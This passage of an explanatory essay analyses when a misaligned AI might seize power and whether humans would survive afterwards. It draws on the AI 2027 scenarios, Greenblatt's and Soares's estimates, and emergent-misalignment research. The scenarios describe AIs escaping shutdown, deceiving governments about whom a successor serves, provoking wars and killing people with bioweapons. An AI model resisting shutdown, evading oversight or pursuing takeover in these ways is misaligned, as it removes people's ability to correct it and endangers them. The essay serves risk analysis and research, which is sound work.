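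Saklakov also argues that stable peace is impossible with an AI that would lose nothing by attacking, a trap much like the one Salib and Goldstein describe. Offering the AI a share might get both sides out of the trap, but people in Saklakov's model have no way to do this.

Impatience and fear of replacement both make waiting less attractive, but impatience can also make takeover less attractive. If γ falls from 0.99 to 0.9 in Saklakov's example, cooperation is worth 9.2r and takeover 9r − C, so the AI would not attack even if C were zero. It cares too little about the distant future to give up one period's reward to secure it. Redwood Research likewise thinks most kinds of impatience make an AI more willing to accept a deal and make takeover less likely, especially if much of the takeover's value to the AI would fade before it was complete. An impatient AI would be dangerous mainly if an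 attack could bring rewards quickly. Otherwise, the AI with the most reason to strike early is one that cares about the long term and expects to lose its chance.

### When the killing comes in two scenarios

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs are both misaligned, and neither wants to fight the other. They persuade their governments to replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which serves the two AIs although people believe it will serve both countries. By late 2029, everyone knows that the machines could overpower humanity, but as weeks pass and they don't, people come to trust them. Consensus-1 keeps waiting because each gain in power makes its success more certain.

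By early 2030, the AI's factories and robots have filled the zones governments set aside for them and large parts of the ocean. For about three months, it builds around the areas where people live. Then it decides that the people are too much in the way, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. It scans the victims' brains and stores the copies for study or possible revival.

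So the killing comes long after people have lost any real power to resist, and its purpose is to make room. This fits the idea that a patient AI would not need mass death to win, but gives less support to the idea that it would need mass death afterwards. A note to the scenario says that if the Earth were special to Agent-4, whose interests Consensus-1 ultimately serves, the materials could come from Mercury and the asteroids instead. People die because sparing them is inconvenient and the AI does not care about them, and an AI that cared slightly more might have accepted the inconvenience.

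The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports that the forecasters later moved their date for superintelligence to 2034 and gave no date for the destruction of humanity. But an AI's reasons for waiting do not depend on the year.

In the other ending of *AI 2027*, people discover that Agent-4 is misaligned and shut it down without a struggle. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, now calls this a flaw and thinks Agent-4 would probably find a way to resist. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) explores what might happen if it did. Expecting a shutdown, Agent-4 escapes, allies with a Chinese AI called Deep-2, and offers its services to governments afraid of falling behind the United States.

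By November 2027, the two AIs, Deep-2 and Agent-4, put their chance of taking over at only 10 per cent, and much of that depends on turning people against each other. They could gather more resources by waiting, but an American AI with far more computing power would soon overtake them, so they decide to provoke a crisis. Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre, and Russia and China threaten a nuclear response if the United States keeps advancing its AI. When the Americans retaliate with restraint, the two AIs conclude that they probably can't start the war they need, and they open negotiations. They agree to leave the Earth alone, and in return Deep-2 gets half of outer space and Agent-4 a quarter. The American AI holds the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies.

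By the reasoning in the worked example, two AIs with a 10 per cent chance of taking everything should have settled for any guaranteed share above 10 per cent, but they got 75 per cent. The American AI shared its makers' dislike of risk and bloodshed, so it preferred a guaranteed quarter to fighting for the whole, even though it would probably have won. The other two expected to become irrelevant if they did nothing, so they had little to lose by carrying out their threat. The terms of a deal therefore depend on how much people fear the alternative as well as on how likely the AI is to win.

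This happier ending is not good evidence that such a deal would work. Its author thinks the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed, leading the AIs to attempt a takeover in the middle of a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to work out. Kokotajlo finds the events a little too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things happen quite often in the exercises his group runs. The two scenarios do show how much an AI's behavior can depend on what it expects to happen to it. Agent-4 will wait for years if it can count on its successors, but is ready to gamble on a world war within a few months if it expects to be shut down.

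### One hasty AI among many

Even if most misaligned AIs would wait, a single-rogue scenario requires only one that would strike early. Suppose developers create 50 different misaligned models, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of finding an early attack worthwhile. The chance that at least one attacks early is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent.

Redwood Research points out that the more different rogue AIs there are, the more likely it is that one of them would benefit from mass deaths, for instance in a pandemic. A weak AI that couldn't defeat governments working normally might have a chance against governments in chaos. It might also overestimate its chances, since a system too weak to win may not be good at judging whether it can. Its attempt could kill a great many people and still fail. Redwood therefore thinks precautions that only delayed an eventual takeover could still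 save lives by preventing earlier, failed attempts.

Redwood guesses that if AIs take over, and their later industrial growth does not wipe people out, seizing and holding power would kill about a quarter of humanity on average, with a 5 per cent chance of extinction. These numbers are not based on data, and the possible death toll ranges from almost nobody to most people.

A failed attack would also alert people to the danger, and they might shut down other AIs that had been waiting to act. Patient AIs would therefore have some reason to stop a hasty one. Relying on this would be unwise, because intervening might expose the patient AIs, and some might see the chaos as their best chance to attack.

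Human rogues are an imperfect comparison for AI because Bostrom's estimate of the apocalyptic residual rests on the great variety of human character, and copies of an AI model vary much less. In *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 work together, and they are far more alike than the members of any human organization. If each copy's motives were as independent as a person's, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to attack, the chance that at least one would want to would be about 26 per cent. If they all shared the same motives, that chance would be only one in a million, but if one copy wanted to attack, all 300,000 would.

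It therefore makes more sense to count models than copies when estimating the chance that some AI will be hasty. In practice, copies differ somewhat because they receive different instructions and information, so one copy might expect an attack to work when the others do not. Someone who got hold of a copy might also retrain it to want something else.

Shared motives also affect what would make the copies hurry. Like the AIs that Shulman describes, individual copies of Agent-4 do not mind being shut down, but the group tries to preserve itself and extend its influence. A plan to replace the whole model would therefore give the group a strong reason to hurry, while a threat to delete one copy would give it almost none.

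The commentary accompanying the AI Futures Project scenario argues that if more companies reach the frontier, the world is more likely to have both a well-behaved powerful AI and a hostile one. The well-behaved AI would have human support, which could include most of the computing power. The hostile one could break laws, act without permission, and concentrate on any field where attack was easier than defence. If there is such a field and one successful attack is enough to cause mass destruction, a large number of peaceful AIs gives little protection.

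In July 2026, the AI Futures Project recommended delaying superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the plan, under which companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly under an international agreement. If new models arrived less often, each would face replacement less often, which on the arithmetic above would weaken one reason to strike early. But openness would make it easier for outsiders to detect a misaligned AI, and an AI that expected to be detected would have a new reason to strike early. The delay would be safest if people could catch such a system while an attack was still too unlikely to succeed to be worth trying.

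## Whether people would survive after an AI had taken power

An AI that had already seized effectively all power would no longer need to strike early, make threats or keep bargains. Whether people survived would depend on what it did next and whether it had any reason to spare them. Among writers who agree that such an AI would permanently end human control, some expect extinction to follow almost automatically, while others think humanity would probably survive in some form, with no say in its future.

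### Half of humanity, on one author's guess

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the rough estimates from Redwood Research in September 2025, thinks humanity is more likely than not to survive a takeover. He guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, there is a 25 per cent chance of extinction and, on average, about half of the people now alive will die. He finds it implausible that everyone would almost certainly die, but he wrote the estimates because someone else's estimate of the deaths seemed much too low to him.

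Greenblatt defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. His unusually broad definition of death includes rewiring someone's brain so thoroughly that a different person results, and replacing someone with a computer copy they would not have accepted on reflection.

He considers three causes of death separately.

| Cause | Chance that it kills a large share of people | Chance of extinction |
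|---|---|---|
| The AI's industrial expansion | 25 per cent | 15 per cent |
| An active wish to kill people or do something as bad to them | 8 per cent | 4 per cent |
| Seizing and holding power | No figure, but a quarter of people die on average | 5 per cent |

The last row applies only if expansion does not cause extinction, which on Greenblatt's figures is true in 85 per cent of cases, so it adds 0.85 × 5, or about 4 points. If the causes never overlap, the total chance of extinction is 15 + 4 + 4, or 23 per cent, which Greenblatt puts at about 25. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he thinks about 35 per cent of people die on average. This adds 0.75 × 35, or about 26 points, so the expected share of people who die is about half.

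His estimate of the chance that expansion spares most people matters most. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and 20 per cent likely that such a motive would not be enough. The chance that a small motive exists and is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70 per cent. He also sees a 30 per cent chance of a much larger motive, which reduces the chance that the motive is not enough from 20 per cent to about 15 and raises the result to 72 per cent. Because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he raises his final estimate to 75 per cent.

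These are one author's guesses, from notes he describes as "pretty low-effort", and his guesses have varied. In a comment on Nate Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt gave a 50 per cent chance that an AI that took over would kill more than 99 per cent of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill the rest, which made extinction 33 per cent likely. He later edited the comment to cut the chance of more than 99 per cent dying to about 20 per cent, so the chance of extinction could be no higher than that.

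### The price of sparing people

Rapid industrial growth could kill people by boiling the oceans or using up the biosphere for energy and materials. To prevent this, the AI could build shelters and move everyone into them, or do more of its building away from Earth. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year.

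A delay would permanently reduce the resources the AI could reach, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are continually passing out of range. But the loss would be tiny. Greenblatt puts it at well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who replied to Soares, guesses between a billionth and a trillionth. A participant in *Quick polls on AGI doom*, a December 2025 survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts the loss from a month's delay at about a trillionth. None of them shows a full calculation, and the estimates differ by a factor of a thousand.

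The share of its resources that the AI would have to use would depend on how much it preserved. Keeping the Earth habitable would take more than keeping people in shelters, though Greenblatt thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth. Scanning people's brains and running the copies on computers might take a trillionth or less, but under his definition many of those people would have died.

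The AI might also surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure known as a Dyson sphere. For people to survive, it would then have to leave a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates how much sunlight the AI would give up. The Earth, with radius r and at distance d from the Sun, receives πr² ÷ (4πd²) of the Sun's light, or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. An AI with many stars would lose a much smaller share of its total energy.

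Sparing people would require so little of an AI that it might do so even if it cared about them only very slightly. Greenblatt applies this argument only to deaths caused by industrial expansion. An AI that needed mass death to win, or that actively wanted people dead, would need a much stronger motive to spare them.

### A small cost with no reason to pay it

Yudkowsky asks why the AI would give up even the small share of the Sun's light that reaches Earth. He compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's light corresponds to $77.18 of that fortune, and Arnault would not send someone $77.18 just because he could afford it. Yudkowsky thinks that whether Arnault would spend the money on, for example, an expensive cookie depends almost entirely on whether he wanted to. If Arnault gave $77.18 each to random causes,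 he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are far more possible causes than that.

An AI that wanted people to live would not need vast resources to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people use about 800 gigawatts, a small fraction of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The universe's abundant resources therefore do little to make people safe unless the AI has some reason to favour them.

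Yudkowsky also does not expect people to be able to buy their sunlight, because they would be in the position of the horses discussed earlier, and the AI could probably get whatever they offered more cheaply elsewhere.

He also doubts that all powerful AIs would have modest ambitions. If an AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. Even if some AIs were content with little, a more ambitious one could still take the sunlight unless the others were willing and able to stop it.

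Soares makes a similar case in *But why would the AI kill us?*. An indifferent AI could take energy from both the Earth and the Sun, although people sometimes suppose it would leave the Earth alone because the Sun has so much more. It would have reason to use the biosphere as fuel as long as that yielded more energy than it took to collect. Even if it left the biosphere alone, the Earth would freeze once the AI had enclosed the Sun.

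Soares also cites the risk that survivors would build a rival AI, and thinks killing them would be easier than monitoring them. This reason is weaker once the AI's victory is complete. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources on security and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious trouble from humans. Another commenter points out that even several AI guards for every person would take few resources. If the AI killed people for security before its victory was complete, Greenblatt would count those deaths as part of the takeover.

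Greenblatt and Soares agree that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all power and no motive of any kind to keep people alive. Soares says that his essay is meant to establish only this, and that expecting extinction also requires an argument that the AI would not care about people. The two disagree about whether an AI would have even a small motive to keep people alive.

### Where a small motive might come from

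An AI's training might leave it with some concern for people. Christiano observes that people spend money on many things they care about only slightly. Humanity would readily spend more than a trillionth of the world's yearly output, or about $100, on preserving the environment, helping aliens, or respecting gods whose existence most people doubt. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way, so it might well care a little about the civilization that created it. He could accept an estimate of 50 per cent for the chance of this, but thinks 10 per cent is too low.

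Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care even slightly about people, and keep caring after reflecting on its values, would be almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole. He finds it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to prefer an improved version. An AI that liked people might replace them with creatures it liked better, just as people who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals and so make nature very different from what it is now.

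This is a serious objection, because a fondness for human-like things would not protect the humans who already exist. One commenter on Soares's essay suggests that an AI trained on human culture could acquire a concern that would protect them, in the form of a norm against trampling on other beings. Such an AI would not want to create humans if there were none, but it would leave existing ones alone. Human writing often expresses this norm, though it also contains many accounts of people breaking it.

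A commenter under Greenblatt's notes puts the chance of an AI caring even a little about people at 10 to 15 per cent at most, and the chance of it acquiring that concern in training at only about 1 per cent. The commenter argues that giving an AI real concern for people would require developers to get so much right that they would probably have prevented the takeover too. Greenblatt uses 85 per cent, and his estimate depends above all on this number. Using 15 per cent instead lowers the chance that a motive exists and is enough from 72 per cent to about 13 (0.15 × 0.85).

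The commenter's argument is less convincing for an AI that cares slightly about people than for one that cares strongly. A thief may care enough about his victims not to kill them, but not enough to leave their money alone. Similarly, developers could fail to prevent a takeover and still make the AI somewhat reluctant to kill.

Trade might also give the AI a motive to spare people. It might expect to meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive or punish it for killing humans. Greenblatt also includes acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. The commenter puts the chance that aliens provide a motive at 5 to 10 per cent. The aliens would have to care about humans in particular, and many kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion other contented beings. Soares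 finds it plausible that an AI would scan people's brains and sell the scans to aliens, but he would not call that survival.

### Paying an AI inside a simulation

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a plan based on one form of this idea. If humanity, or a similar species, builds an AI that shares its values and then settles much of the universe, it could run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations would be realistic enough that a newly powerful AI could not tell whether it was inside one.

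If the simulated AI took over without harming people, and altered itself so that it would leave them in peace for at least a billion years, the simulators would reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it harmed people, or tried to find out whether its world was real before making that commitment, the most it could expect would be a computer to run on. A misaligned AI in the real world would have to consider that it might be in one of these simulations, which would give it a reason to spare people even if it cared nothing for them.

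Let p be the probability the AI assigns to being in such a simulation. On Matolcsi's figures, an AI that spares people gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one, the Earth, if it is not. If the AI values all planets equally, it should spare people when 10p > 1 − p, so p only has to exceed 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

But this leaves out what the AI would lose by delaying. If it could reach a billion galaxies with a hundred billion stars each, losing a trillionth of its resources would mean losing 100 million stars. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would not give up so many for an uncertain chance of ten planets. The simulators could offer more, but the plan would then depend on their being much more generous. The plan works better for an AI that mainly wants to survive or to finish a limited task, because it would gain little from more stars and could lose everything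 if the simulators switched it off.

Matolcsi answers objections that Soares had already raised to a very similar idea. One is that people may succeed too rarely. Some physicists think every quantum event splits the world into parallel histories, and Soares suspects that humanity's success or failure is already nearly settled in almost all the histories that branch from the present. If winning would take 75 coincidences, each with even odds, the histories in which people lost would outweigh those in which they won by a factor of about 2⁷⁵, or nearly 40 billion trillion. The winners would then have too little to trade for even one star on the losers' behalf. Matolcsi replies that the comparison could instead start 200 years ago, when events might have gone very differently.

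Soares also doubts that the winners could guess what AIs in other histories wanted. Simulations reduce this problem, because the simulators can watch each AI to find out what it wants. Finally, Soares thinks the winners would find better uses for their resources. Matolcsi answers that only a few people need to disagree, and promises to contribute from his own share if he survives to receive one.

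The plan is clever, but it depends on promises about the future that nobody can guarantee, and on how an AI with an unfamiliar mind would reason about them. Greenblatt notes that the AI would have to care about at least one of these forms of trade.

### When a small motive is not enough

Even an AI that preferred people to live might not give up a billionth of its resources for them. The commenter under Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts killing one person as a loss of 1 and using one star as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars. The commenter offers these figures to show how an AI might care enough to spare people, but if sparing them meant giving up 100 million stars, as in the calculation above, this AI would let them die. It would spare them only if doing so took less than about a twelfth of a trillionth of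 its resources.

This AI places a fixed value on human lives, so the more it stands to gain from the universe, the more easily that gain outweighs its concern for people. Another AI might value proportional gains, so that each doubling of its resources adds the same value. If its resources are R, we can represent their value to it as the natural logarithm, ln R. Giving up a share c of them then reduces that value by −ln(1 − c), which is almost exactly c when c is small, whatever the size of R. Sparing people would take about a billionth of this AI's resources, so it would lose about a billionth of a unit of value whether it owned one galaxy or a billion. A very slight concern for people would be enough to outweigh that loss.

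People behave more like the second AI, at least some of the time. Few of us would kill everyone on an inhabited planet to gain a distant galaxy, because most of us have a rule against killing that we don't revise whenever we become richer. An AI might learn such a rule. But Greenblatt's argument requires the AI's concern to take this form, or someone to pay it enough. A mild preference for human survival wouldn't suffice, so his 85 per cent looks high. Still, extinction would be nearly certain only if such motives were very rare, which neither Soares nor Yudkowsky establishes in these essays.

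Greenblatt considers several things, including impatience, that could override a small motive if an AI had one. If an AI valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, it would lose about 0.9 per cent of the total value by waiting a month, which is almost nine million times a billionth. Such an AI would also have less reason to take over, as the earlier calculation showed.

Competition among AIs could also make an AI lose more by sparing people. Suppose two AIs of equal size are each doubling their industry every month, and one pauses for a month to build shelters for people. It ends up half the size of its rival. If they divide the universe in proportion to their size, it gets a third instead of half. It has lost a sixth of the universe by pausing, although the two AIs together have lost almost nothing. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, but each would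 have to trust the other to pause.

Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage so quickly that there would be no long struggle over resources. If he is right, the surviving AI could be patient and generous, which removes one reason to expect extinction. But he does not expect it to want to be generous.

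An AI with a small motive to spare people might also neglect to act on it. Individuals and organizations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, even when doing so would take little effort. Greenblatt thinks an AI reorganizing a whole planet might do better, and considers such neglect plausible but unlikely. His 20 per cent estimate of the chance that a small motive would not be enough covers neglect, impatience and competition.

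### A space station, a bunker or a zoo

People might survive an AI takeover in conditions that few would welcome. The survey *Quick polls on AGI doom* asked readers for the mildest outcome that they would still call doom. In one option, the AI keeps about a thousand people alive on a space station forever. In another, a thousand people wait in a bunker while the AI's industry overheats the Earth, and their descendants eventually repopulate the planet. The AI might also freeze people and thaw them when the Earth has recovered. In the mildest takeover on the list, which is bloodless, the AI prevents people from building a rival or settling space but interferes little with their lives, and they quickly become much better off.

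If only a thousand people survived, humanity would have avoided extinction, but only about one person in eight million would have lived. Greenblatt's figure for deaths is therefore more relevant than his figure for extinction to anyone who mainly wants to know whether they and their children would live.

A critic of the survey doubts that outcomes between extinction and prosperity are stable, since people who are powerless, useless and in the way tend not to survive for long. This is a fair worry if people survive because they are briefly useful, but it applies less if the AI spares them because of a lasting rule or a very small but permanent concern for them.

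Greenblatt thinks that whether people would survive a takeover should make little difference to what they do now. There would be strong reasons to prevent a takeover whether it would kill 25 or 90 per cent of people on average, and whether extinction was 10 or 90 per cent likely. People would lose control in any case, and the long-term future would probably be much worse. Christiano likewise considers the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it is 10, 50 or 90 per cent.

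Most people may not count disempowerment as doom. In the survey, about 80 per cent of the 21 people who answered the question did not. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it suggests that even people who follow the subject may care much more about staying alive than about who controls distant galaxies. A commenter on Soares's essay argues that telling such people a takeover would almost certainly kill them is deceptive if it isn't true, just as it would be deceptive for climate activists to claim that missing an emissions target would soon kill everyone.

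People's expectations of survival could also affect whether a takeover succeeds. Threats work only on people who expect to be spared if they obey, so an AI that relied on threats would want governments to believe that most people would live, whether or not that was true.

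## Whether an AI could want human deaths for their own sake

Threats, trade and cheap shelters would not save people from an AI that wanted them dead as an end in itself. In his notes for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt considers this motive unlikely but possible. An AI might acquire it if training left the AI with a hostile character, if its goal happened to be about people, or if a person gave it the goal of killing people.

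### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to do one bad thing could make it hostile in general, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the version later published in *Nature*, describes the main experiment. The team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small, specialized dataset. The dataset contained 6,000 coding tasks with answers that had undisclosed security flaws.

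Afterwards the model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time to a set of questions unrelated to programming, while the original model gave none. When the team asked for its philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. Other models showed the effect too, including one from Alibaba.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested whether the wrongness of the answers caused the hostility. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on either correct or incorrect answers about code, health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. Only the incorrect answers made the model hostile. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

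The same thing happened to a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so the hostility was not just a failure of that training. It also happened when the researchers trained a reasoning model using only a score for each answer and rewarded wrong answers. Because a score carries very little information, Wang and colleagues suspected that the hostile character was already in the model.

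### Villains in the training data

They looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to a recognizable idea. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features were related to sarcasm.

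Their explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and a villain is a character who would give bad advice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a villain writes flawed code half the time and a competent helper does so 1 per cent of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the author is a villain rather than a competent helper by 50. But it doesn't change the odds between the villain and a well-meaning bungler who also writes flawed code half the time. This is only a rough picture of fine-tuning, but it suggests why the same training could leave a model hostile in some answers and harmless in others.

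In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the kinds of text that villainous personas in language models come from. The developers of the four models they studied had published the weights but not the training data, so the researchers searched a million other web pages for text that activated the models' hostile persona features. They found stories about dark characters, accounts of domination and coercive control, and many fan pages and opinionated blogs. Strengthening one feature in a Google model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. Strengthening another feature produced the statement "One world, one people, all worshipping me".

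The models became coherently hostile when fine-tuned on questions and answers that another AI had written from the web pages, but not when fine-tuned on the pages themselves. After fine-tuning on the questions and answers, up to about 10 per cent of a model's answers were misaligned, compared with about 4 per cent for the same model when the source pages were random. Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that fine-tuning attaches a character the model already knows to its role as an assistant, rather than creating a new one. They did not show that these pages, or pages like them, had caused the models to learn the features.

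If this is right, the model learned its hostility from humans, and what the character wants will depend on what villains usually want. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) reports what models trained on false trivia said they would do with complete freedom. Their answers included world domination, personal power, chaos, self-preservation and the milder aim of managing the user's life. A ruler needs subjects, so an AI that really wanted to dominate or enslave people would have a reason to keep many of them alive. It would resemble a tyrant more than the man who wants everyone dead. But fiction also has villains who want to destroy the world, and a model could learn to imitate them.

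### A goal, a role or neither

A hostile sentence does not show why a model produced it. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026), a critique of research on humanlike misbehaviour in AI, points out that the same output can come from an ambiguous instruction, role-play, a habit that training happened to reward, or a real goal. A goal has to guide what an AI does, and an AI that only says humans should be slaves has done nothing to enslave them.

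Some of the hostility may be neither a goal nor a role, because unusual training can apparently weaken a model's good behaviour without teaching it anything malicious. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on harmless but peculiar material. About 6 per cent of its coherent answers were misaligned after training on unpopular tastes in art and design, and about 5 per cent after training on toilet-related subjects. The misaligned share also depended on the scoring method, ranging from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent when they rescored identical answers with different AI judges and slightly different cut-offs, so we can learn little from differences of a few points between experiments. These effects are too small to explain away a jump from nothing to 20 per cent in GPT-4o.

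Asking the models about themselves doesn't settle the matter. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a Qwen model on six kinds of bad material and asked whether a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned AI fitted it better. After training on risky financial, medical or sporting advice, the models chose the misaligned description at least 96 per cent of the time. After training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, they chose the aligned description every time, even though they also gave many harmful answers. The insecure-code model recognized its own harmless answers 97 per cent of the time but its most harmful ones only 14 per cent.

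An AI's statement about whether it wants people dead is poor evidence either way. Weckauff and colleagues note that a model that calls itself evil may simply be continuing to play an evil character. Harmful models may also describe themselves as good.

Consistency is a better test, because a goal should persist when the question is repeated. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, put each of 175 questions to a model 20 times and had another AI group the answers so that no single agent could sincerely hold answers from two different groups. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls into group k, the spread is H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, and e^H is the effective number of positions. A model that split evenly between two positions would score 2. Ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06, while a model fine-tuned on insecure code scored about 2.4.

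When Graham and colleagues asked the insecure-code model whether it had goals its developers had not intended, it once answered that it sought maximum power and influence, and another time that it wanted to make the world a better place, no matter what it took. A different model, fine-tuned on harmless facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often identified itself as Hitler, but it was equally likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?"

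These models do not seem to have any stable goal, let alone a stable wish for human deaths. Damage from the fine-tuning may explain part of the inconsistency, since the insecure-code model also scored 16 points lower in school mathematics, but other models contradicted themselves without any such loss. A more realistic hostile AI might be more coherent. When Graham and colleagues mixed ordinary material into a different, politically slanted dataset, the resulting models were as consistent as the original.

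The hostility also depends on the question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning helped to predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This is consistent with the model playing a role that only some questions invite, though a real goal could also be more relevant to some questions than to others.

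This hostility is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues found that retraining on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misaligned answers from a model that had been trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Retraining can therefore suppress the general hostility while leaving some of the original bad habit. Easy reversal makes a deep-seated goal less likely but does not rule it out, because the models had no opportunity to resist. An AI that could recognize and evade retraining might be much harder to correct.

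Better evidence would come from testing whether a model kills simulated people when doing so lowers its score. Researchers could give it a long task in a simulated world that includes an opportunity to kill. A model that wanted deaths should take that opportunity under many different wordings, and should try another method if one failed, while a model playing a villain should stop once the scene no longer called for one. Offering the model complete control over a population that stayed alive would help to show whether it wanted the deaths or the power. Running the same tests on models fine-tuned on odd but harmless material would show how much of the behaviour came from fine-tuning alone.

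The difference between a role and a goal matters most for long plans. If a model chose the hostile option 20 per cent of the time and each choice were independent, it would make ten hostile choices in a row about once in ten million attempts (0.2¹⁰). But choices within one task are not independent, because a model reads what it has already written, and ten hostile choices make an eleventh more likely. Graham and colleagues compared separate answers to the same question, so their results do not show how long a model would stay in a hostile role.

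A model that was only role-playing a killer could still kill people if it controlled real equipment. New instructions might be enough to stop it, whereas an AI with a stable goal would treat them as an obstacle.

### Goals that are about people

An AI could also develop goals about people without having a hostile character. Humans are prominent in its training because they wrote what it reads and often judge what it writes. Greenblatt accepts that an AI might form goals about them for this reason, but he thinks that on reflection it would probably care about something less specific than what happens to the people now alive. Someone who learns to love music on the family piano rarely comes to value that piano above all other instruments. But people do sometimes keep such attachments, and nobody knows how an AI would revise its goals.

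Even if an AI's goal were still about people, it would seldom be a wish for their deaths. An AI that wanted human approval would need living people to give it. It might rewire their brains to make them more approving, but it would have no reason to kill everyone. Goals that could be met if everyone were dead, such as ending all human complaints, are more worrying. An AI with that goal could make everyone content or kill everyone. It would want the deaths only as a means, so making everyone content would also work, but killing might be easier.

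An AI would probably come to want human deaths for their own sake only if its training rewarded something very close to them. A military system that earned points for every simulated enemy it killed would be a more plausible candidate than a chatbot. Even that system might instead learn to value the points, victory or the destruction of one kind of target.

### Spite

Spite is a willingness to give something up in order to make someone else worse off. Suppose an AI values its own gain x minus a fraction λ of people's gain y, so that its utility is x − λy. A deal would give each side 3, while an attack would give the AI 2 and people nothing. An AI without spite prefers the deal. A spiteful AI values the deal at 3 − 3λ and the attack at 2, so if λ is greater than one third, it attacks even though the deal would give it more, because the deal would also benefit people.

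Competition could teach an AI to behave like this. If its reward is its own score minus the average score of n rivals, giving up c points to take h points from one rival raises its reward when h is greater than nc. With one rival, the harm only has to exceed the AI's own loss, but with 20 it has to be more than 20 times that loss. Two-player contests are therefore the most likely to teach spite. However, an AI trained in them would learn to harm its opponents, and it might not generalize this to people who had never been opponents.

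Bargaining could also encourage spite. If others know that an agent will take revenge even when doing so harms the agent itself, they have more reason not to cross it. Training could reward this reputation and leave an AI with a terminal desire for revenge, even though the desire arose because it was useful. People could avoid provoking such an AI by giving in beforehand, but once they had provoked it, an offer of resources might not stop it from retaliating.

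A purely spiteful AI, one that wanted people to do as badly as possible, might prefer to keep them alive and miserable, because death ends a person's losses as well as their gains. Greenblatt raises the related possibility that an AI might harm humans to carry out a threat against someone else who cared about them. He thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death, but finds it unclear why anyone would care about doing this to a powerless group of humans.

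### When a person gives the order

An AI could also try to kill everyone without any of these accidents if somebody told it to, as the makers of ChaosGPT did in 2023. That agent managed only some research and a few tweets, but this is little comfort now that far more capable agents exist. The episode is poor evidence that GPT-4, the model it ran on, wanted people dead, because the same model would have worked on a harmless task if given one instead.

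Kallenborn and Ackerman consider a much more powerful version, in which terrorists control or inspire a superintelligence that takes over society, makes the Earth unliveable or exterminates humanity. In 2023 they put the immediate risk at zero, because nobody had built a superintelligence. They expected the later risk to depend on how hard one was to build. If building one took a huge data centre, most terrorists would have no access, but a radicalized computer scientist who worked there might. Terrorists could also sabotage the safeguards on someone else's system. A government might remove those safeguards in its haste to hunt terrorists down, in which case extinction could follow even if the terrorists had not wanted it.

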